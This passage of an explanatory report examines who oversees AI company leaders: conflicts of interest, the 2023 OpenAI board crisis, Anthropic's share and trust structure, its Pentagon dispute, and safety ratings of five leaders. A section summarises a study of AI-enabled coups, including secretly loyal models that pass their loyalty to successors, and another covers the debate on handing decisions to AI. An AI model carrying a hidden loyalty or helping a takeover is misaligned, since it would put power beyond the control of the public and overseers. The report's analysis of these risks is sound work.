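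The number of investments may also overstate the conflict. Hundreds of companies now describe themselves as AI companies, and a small stake in one that sells software to restaurants would barely gain value from a rule on frontier models. A few large holdings would matter more, so the missing information on the investments' value is a serious gap.

Sacks opposes most regulation of AI, as do many conservatives with no technology investments. He might have given Trump the same advice if he had owned none, but neither Trump nor the public could check whether he would have.

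A waiver gives limited reassurance because the White House wanted Sacks in the job and also decided whether his investments disqualified him. A waiver would be more convincing if it came from an independent ethics office with the power to refuse it, especially if the office published the value of each holding as a broad range.

### Musk's influence in Washington

Elon Musk had plenty of influence with Trump after spending more than $250 million to help elect him, though he never became Trump's special adviser on AI. In December 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Trump asking him to set conflict-of-interest rules for Musk. Musk then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, as a special government employee until May 2025. His companies had large government contracts, and he owned the AI company xAI.

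The White House said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest. That left Musk to identify his own conflicts, a task that people did badly in experiments by Babcock and colleagues.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE was using a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyse government data, and that its staff had encouraged the Department of Homeland Security to use it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular product. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Reuters that Musk might have broken the criminal conflict-of-interest law if he had taken part in the decision to use Grok, though Reuters did not establish that he had.

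Musk could have gained even without giving an order. Government staff who know that a powerful colleague owns a product may choose it to please him, and recusal does not prevent this.

Musk's influence over his rivals had limits. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Musk publicly claimed that they didn't have the money, but Trump supported the project anyway. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Musk had tried to stop OpenAI's plan for a data centre in Abu Dhabi unless xAI could take part, and had failed. The episodes are evidence that a president can resist an adviser with a conflict of interest, but also that Musk used his access against a competitor.

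### AI executives on government boards

President Biden's administration also gave AI executives an official role. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. Its 22 members included Altman, Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, said he had avoided social media companies, so Musk and Zuckerberg were not on the board.

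In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do. The executives on the board had therefore helped write guidance that their own companies could ignore without penalty. The department had little power to make the guidance binding, so it would be unfair to blame the executives for the lack of penalties. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board.

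The council of science and technology advisers that Trump filled in March 2026 has a similar problem. Zuckerberg and Huang can give the president useful information, but almost any advice they offer about AI will affect their companies. This is easier to manage with a large board than with a single adviser, because members can correct one another, but only if their interests conflict. Meta and OpenAI compete, but both would gain from weaker rules, and a rival's presence does not protect the public from a position that every company shares.

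US law recognises that advisers often have conflicts. An official can let an employee serve on an advisory committee despite a financial interest if the government's need for that person outweighs the risk. Other members serve as "representatives", who openly speak for an industry or another group and aren't subject to the conflict law. Calling an executive a representative is more honest than treating them as a neutral expert, but the label would make no sense for someone with the power to decide.

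### Selling shares, blind trusts and recusal

Disclosure tells other people about a conflict but leaves it in place. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Their examples of stronger measures include the rules that separated accounting firms' auditing from their consulting.

Divestment, or selling the investment, removes the financial interest. Henry Paulson, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, sold almost $500 million of its shares when he became US Treasury secretary in 2006. An AI founder who joined a regulator could do the same, although shares in a private company are harder to sell and the sale might give someone else control of the company. The founder would still have friends there and might hope to return.

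Divestment works less well for executives who stay in their jobs. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he still wanted the company to succeed and had invested in other businesses that might trade with it.

A blind trust is a weaker alternative to selling. The official hands their investments to an independent trustee, who can buy and sell without telling them what the trust owns. This works for a varied collection of shares, because the official gradually stops knowing what the trust holds. But founders who put $20 billion of their company's stock into a trust would know what was in it until the trustee sold the shares.

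Recusal suits a conflict that affects only a small part of the job. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company that Altman chaired and had invested in. Altman recused himself from the talks, so other people could negotiate the contract while he carried on with the rest of his work.

OpenAI's chief executive couldn't recuse himself from every decision that affects the company's value and still run it. Whether to release a model is one of the most important commercial decisions a chief executive makes. Other executives couldn't simply take over, because many of them own shares and report to him. For recusal to work, release decisions would have to go to directors or outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and don't depend on him for their jobs.

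A regulator who kept shares in an AI company would have the same difficulty. US conflict-of-interest law covers rules for a small, identifiable industry as well as decisions about a single firm, so the regulator would have to recuse themselves from much of the job. Trump avoided this problem by choosing Jay Clayton, an outsider, to lead his task force.

Governments tend to abandon recusal when they most need the recused official. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had agreed to stay out of matters involving Goldman Sachs even after selling his shares. In September 2008, when the financial crisis threatened Goldman and other banks, he received a waiver that let him deal with the firm. The government could hardly have managed the crisis without him, but that was also when people had most reason to worry about favouritism. An AI emergency could force an agency to choose within hours between waiving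 a recusal and doing without the official, so it would need a deputy with no conflict and the authority to act.

OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions is meant to address the conflict of interest without removing anyone. It gives directors a legal reason to accept a loss, which they can cite to investors who complain. But it depends on directors noticing when those interests have influenced them, and the earlier experiments suggest that a warning alone won't make them notice. The board could add the step that did help by requiring each director to write down the best reasons against a release before voting on it.

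## Who can overrule or remove an executive

A board that has written down the best reasons against a release still needs the power to stop it. One way to test an executive's accountability is to identify who could overrule them and ask whether those people would do it. Company documents usually specify who has this power, but it is harder to predict whether they would use it, because they may have too much to lose. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back.

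### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, and investors had no board seats or votes. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who didn't work there: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

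- Friday 17 November: Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out minutes before the public. Brockman resigned that evening.
- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety practices. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back.
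- Sunday 19 November: Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video service Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
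- Tuesday 21 November: Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible, because it offered them jobs, supplied the computers OpenAI ran on and had a licence to use its technology. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the employees had left, the directors would have controlled an almost empty company while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

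The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

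The directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, so the episode doesn't show that staff would revolt over a delayed release. Staff could also push for caution by refusing to work on a model they thought unsafe. But employees who own shares have some of the same financial interests as their chief executive, so a board can't count on their support when caution is expensive.

### What the attorneys general changed

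In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They supervise charities in the states where OpenAI has its legal home and its headquarters, so they could have gone to court to block the restructuring. In October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead in return for concessions, including these:

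- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

The committee's power is probably the most useful of these. The committee can stop one release without dismissing anybody, so using that power is less likely to start a crisis.

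The foundation's power over the company is weaker in practice. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a dangerous release, mostly the same people would have to overrule that decision as foundation directors. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, so it loses money when the company does, although it would spend that money on charity.

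Jennings and Bonta don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs, and as elected officials they have a public mandate that executives lack. California sued the company in November 2026, but an attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to learn about it in time and persuade a judge to act quickly.

Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

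### How founders outvote the other shareholders

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, let a founder control that process while owning a small part of the company.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, and can choose every director. With ten votes a share, a founder needs just over 9% of the shares to outvote everyone else.

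Mark Zuckerberg held roughly 13% of Meta's shares but about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his majority to replace them.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives an example of the possible cost when shareholders cannot overrule an executive. Some Meta shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and they could not have won a vote without Zuckerberg's support. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

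At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 52% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 filings. Neither has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is therefore easier to remove than Zuckerberg. The head of Google DeepMind is easier still, since Pichai could remove him himself.

Elon Musk's position is closer to Zuckerberg's. Before it absorbed xAI and went public in 2026, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that Musk held about 79% of the votes and 42% of the shares. Those figures are out of date, but The Straits Times reports that the June listing also concentrated power with him.

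One safety advantage of founder control is that impatient investors can't force a founder to release a model. OpenAI's investors helped to reverse a decision by directors whose duty was to humanity, and nobody could do that to a founder with 61% of the votes. Ordinary shareholders don't represent the public, and a majority of them might want to move faster than the founder does. But a founder with that much control can also ignore shareholders who want more caution, and at Meta and SpaceX nobody else inside the company can overrule the founder.

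### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of shares. Two classes consist of a single share each, and these two shares decide who controls the company:

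- The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company that seven of Anthropic's co-founders set up. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.
- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors.

Neither share entitles its holder to any of the company's profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors through a special class of shares.

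Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, a majority of the seven decides how to cast the 50.1%, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three others. Those three could include his sister Daniela, the company's president. The other founders could outvote him.

Anthropic's seven founders also have votes through their ordinary shares, in addition to the 50.1% they hold together. Each founder's personal holding carries about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together the seven have about 61%, similar to Mark Zuckerberg's share at Meta. They can sell shares without losing the 50.1%, and each sold about $280 million worth at the offer price in November. Founders at other companies usually lose votes when they sell supervoting shares, so control at Anthropic depends less on having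 money at risk.

### Could the trust dismiss Amodei?

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They elect four directors, and would have to persuade those directors to vote for the dismissal or replace any who refused. Even then, Amodei could stay on as a director, because the founders' votes control the election of the other three.

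Anthropic's trustees are in some ways well placed to check its executives. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company, and unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust doesn't get richer when the company's value rises. The trustees also elect their own successors, so investors and founders can't simply pick more compliant ones. But the trustees have no more of a public mandate than the founders do.

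Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an April 2026 announcement that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. By early October, however, one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors on each side, and the rules at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. He might therefore have had the deciding vote on a proposal from the trust's directors, at least until the trustees filled the seat.

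The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. If this reading is right, Anthropic's employees could use their votes as well as threaten to leave, which was all OpenAI's employees could do in 2023.

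Before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could also terminate the arrangement. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly what such a vote would require.

Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board and sits on its nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on nominating committees, but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If its trustees can't judge a technical dispute, they may defer to the people who built the model.

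Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the trust will have more influence. The board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. That makes a hostile takeover harder, but shareholders would also need longer to replace bad directors.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the pause in releases. New shareholders who disliked the decision could not outvote the founders, and they could not have done so if he had decided to release a model too early.

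### The test applied to five companies

| Company | Who could remove the executive | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the foundation that appoints it | The two boards have had nearly the same members, and staff and investors reversed the last attempt |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | The founders may be able to overrule the trust with employees' support |
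| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive or its board | Page and Brin could outvote other shareholders if they wanted to keep the executive |
| Meta | The board, in principle | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | The board, in principle | Musk's voting control |

A government can overrule any of these executives without removing them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within days of its release, whatever the founders or trustees wanted. Readers who find the company boards inadequate may therefore want the government to decide, though a government can also misuse its power, and it has police and soldiers to enforce its decisions.

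### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

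Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. The law in that case requires evidence of a bad motive, and the judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising their views on how to use AI.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority thought officials could reasonably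 fear that the model would refuse to cooperate while lives were at risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon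 can keep Claude out of its systems, though other parts of the government can still use it.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. An army can't rely on a product that might stop working during an operation, and voters didn't choose Amodei to decide which operations are acceptable. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from another company. According to the California ruling, officials went further and retaliated against a critic. A regulator with the power to block models could also retaliate, by finding safety problems at companies that annoyed the president.

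The best argument against giving a government sole control is that if it had owned Claude, no outside company could have refused the military's terms. But that is also a reason to have courts and legislators check officials, as they did here. Two courts examined the Pentagon's reasons in public, and one ruled against it. Someone who objects to a chief executive's decision to release a model usually has no comparable way to challenge it beforehand.

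### Oversight by several democracies

Amodei would prefer several governments to share control. CBS asked him in September whether he would be willing to give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", and that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He said he didn't know about "handing over" Anthropic, but suggested some form of joint governance by elected governments.

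Joint control would make abuse harder, though the voting rule would matter. Suppose five democracies oversaw frontier models and any three of them could approve a release. No single government could force a dangerous model through or block a company's product out of spite. If all five had to agree, a reckless majority couldn't approve a model over one government's objection, but any government could hold up a safe model to win a concession on something else. Most of the leading companies are American, so the system would also depend on the United States obeying decisions it disliked.

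Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, points out that Amodei told CBS joint governance would be "the work of years", but has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, executives will make the most important decisions before governments are ready. The newsletter also argues that a democratic process would start with whether to build such systems at all, while Amodei has already decided to build them.

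Amodei's proposal for a federal agency partly addresses the point about timing, since one country could create a regulator sooner than several countries could agree on one. An American agency would have the weakness he fears in a single government. But it would need a company's staff to carry out its orders, and the company could challenge those orders in court.

### Using AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could all use AI to take over a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that obstacle. The study describes three dangers:

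1. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
2. Someone could secretly train an AI system to be loyal to them. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until a later version ran military equipment.
3. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself, and use them to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or develop weapons.

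A head of state could probably manage the first most easily, since governments already command armies. The head of an AI company would have better opportunities for the other two, because the company trains the systems and has access to them before anyone else.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so the study relies on reasoning about what future systems could do. But both sides of the Pentagon dispute raised milder versions of the study's concerns. Fully autonomous weapons would remove soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to put the company's wishes above the military's. Anthropic publishes its restrictions, but a secret loyalty would be much harder to find.

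Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup, and that outsiders check whether the companies follow them. They also want companies to test their systems for secret loyalties and give more than one group access to powerful AI abilities. A company could start by preventing anyone, including its chief executive, from changing a model's training without other people's approval. Its embedded evaluators would then need to check for models that secretly obey the person in charge and models that work against their developers.

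## Which industry leader to trust

A secretly loyal model would be most dangerous in the hands of an untrustworthy executive, so the case for executive oversight depends partly on which executive gets the job. People who have worked with the candidates are best placed to judge them. But several AI companies exist because their founders didn't trust one of the other candidates to build advanced AI.

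### Companies founded on distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI project. He thought stopping people from developing advanced AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought Demis Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

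Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They argued that a technology as dangerous as AI might need an unusual corporate structure, according to a New Yorker article quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

By 2017 the founders distrusted one another too. They planned to create a for-profit company to raise money, and Musk wanted initial control of it. In an email that September, Brockman and Sutskever objected that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They reminded him that he had worried about Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

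Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Altman became chief executive the following year. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

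Each new company gave its founders more say over safety but also added a competitor to the race. Some founders may have wanted power as much as safety. Still, they couldn't agree on whom to trust, even though they knew one another and the technology well.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. He wanted the court to remove both men from their jobs and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026).

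In October 2025 Sutskever testified in the lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's outside directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But he also said that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved. He recalled that, soon after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger, which he opposed, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

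On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The jury considered only the deadline, not whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, but that may be difficult because the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

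Parts of the case continue, although Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes it as closed. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, Musk and xAI still have competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and face counterclaims from OpenAI. The judge doubts the competition claims because AI companies compete so fiercely, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest, but the court hadn't granted one by late summer.

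Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over the way Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled in September, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's trial is due to start on 15 March 2027.

According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the California lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. He could have had both a real grievance and a commercial motive. The trial gave people outside the industry a rare chance to hear sworn evidence and decide whether OpenAI's leaders had kept their word, but it ended without settling that question.

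### The New Yorker's profile of Altman

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman's honesty in a New Yorker profile, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (2026). They describe a call after his dismissal in which the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he didn't recall the remark but didn't deny it.

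The profile also describes an argument between Altman and the Amodeis before they left OpenAI. Altman had attributed a complaint about them to another executive. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who denied having said anything. Altman then reportedly denied making the claim. He told the magazine that he remembered it differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) notes that Altman cooperated with the investigation and gave the reporters many interviews. Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, disputed the investigation's account of how Altman left that firm. thezvi thought the article was mostly fair but said it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. The critic Gary Marcus saw it as a reason for outside review of Altman's decisions. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*,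 he asks whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack.

Several people who worked with Altman at different times made similar complaints, which is stronger evidence than one person's account. But the Amodeis, Sutskever and Murati all went on to run competing companies, and some of the complaints came from the same sources. A fair comparison would also require investigating the other leaders just as thoroughly, because a person who has attracted less scrutiny can look more honest than he is.

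### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People choosing an overseer would also want to know whether that overseer planned to keep making the decisions. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that executives at other companies were objecting to the view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Some employees associated with Amodei reportedly thought people should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*.

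Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good.

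Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He wrote that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if AI or an autocracy made better decisions than a democracy. He distinguished rule by AI from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often supports. He also wanted limits on AI building its successors, and accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products.

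Amodei's critics have some evidence from inside Anthropic. An old internal slide by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase was in brackets in a question about that vision, so it is hard to tell how seriously Kaplan meant it. Obsolete asked Amodei whether he disowned the phrase and hadn't received a reply when it published.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that when lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This is consistent with his denial if he meant tasks such as medical diagnosis, but not if he meant deciding how much risk society should take. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give people orders. The prediction suggests that he has long expected to face this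 question, though it isn't an endorsement.

Altman similarly told Forbes in February 2026 that he ultimately wanted an AI system to run OpenAI and that he "would never stand in the way of that" (reported in Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). Running a company isn't the same as running a country, but if OpenAI's chief executive had the final say on dangerous models, an AI in that job would have it too.

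Companies could also hand control to AI systems without anyone choosing to. Altman said companies had to guard against accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control, and take competitive pressure into account, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. If people approve that work without understanding it, they have given up some control, whatever their chief executive believes. A company could make its position clear by publishing a list of the decisions its AI systems can make without a person's approval.

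### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, grades the leading companies twice a year. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). Seven AI and governance experts assessed nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

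NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that no company received an A in any category, and that the experts thought all nine were failing to prepare for AI that could threaten humanity's existence. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), they also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, which the experts called "moving the goalposts".

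The grades rely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so they partly measure how much a company discloses. xAI didn't answer the survey, which reasonably counts against its openness but also left the experts with less information about its safety work. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and xAI's F suggests that his donation didn't lead to a lenient grade.

A high overall grade can also hide a serious problem. Krishan (2026) notes in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". News reports had linked Claude to the targeting of a girls' school in Iran, where a strike killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that such a use wouldn't have broken Anthropic's rules because a person made the final decision.

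The July grades came out before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's break-ins. They also rate companies, not individual executives. Hassabis, for example, answers to Alphabet's chief executive and can't set all of Google's policies.

### Five leaders compared

All five leaders can be compared directly on one promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish policies for managing severe risks. Four did. xAI had published only a draft by then, and it finished the policy more than three months after a deadline it had set itself.

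Their other commitments are harder to compare. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

The leaders' records on candour also vary. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, and within days the company apologised and explained what had gone wrong. The next month Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those rules after Reuters asked about them.

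| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | Musk | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept | Published a safety policy on time; admitted evaluators, with less access than he promised | Published a safety policy on time; kept limits on military use despite government pressure | Published a safety policy on time | Published a draft safety policy on time | Published a safety policy on time |
| Commitments broken or weakened | The safety team never received its promised computing power | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Google dropped its pledge on weapons | xAI missed its deadline for a final policy | Meta weakened earlier safety commitments |
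| Financial stake | Told the Senate in 2023 that he had no OpenAI shares; has other investments that could benefit | Sold about $280 million of Anthropic shares in November 2026 and kept others | Any holding in Alphabet is not public | About 42% of SpaceX before its listing | About 13% of Meta |
| Candour about incidents | OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited what it could examine | Anthropic disclosed its break-ins more than three months after the first test began | Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making it available | xAI explained Grok's praise of Hitler within days, but didn't answer the institute's survey | Meta changed its chatbot rules after a journalist asked |
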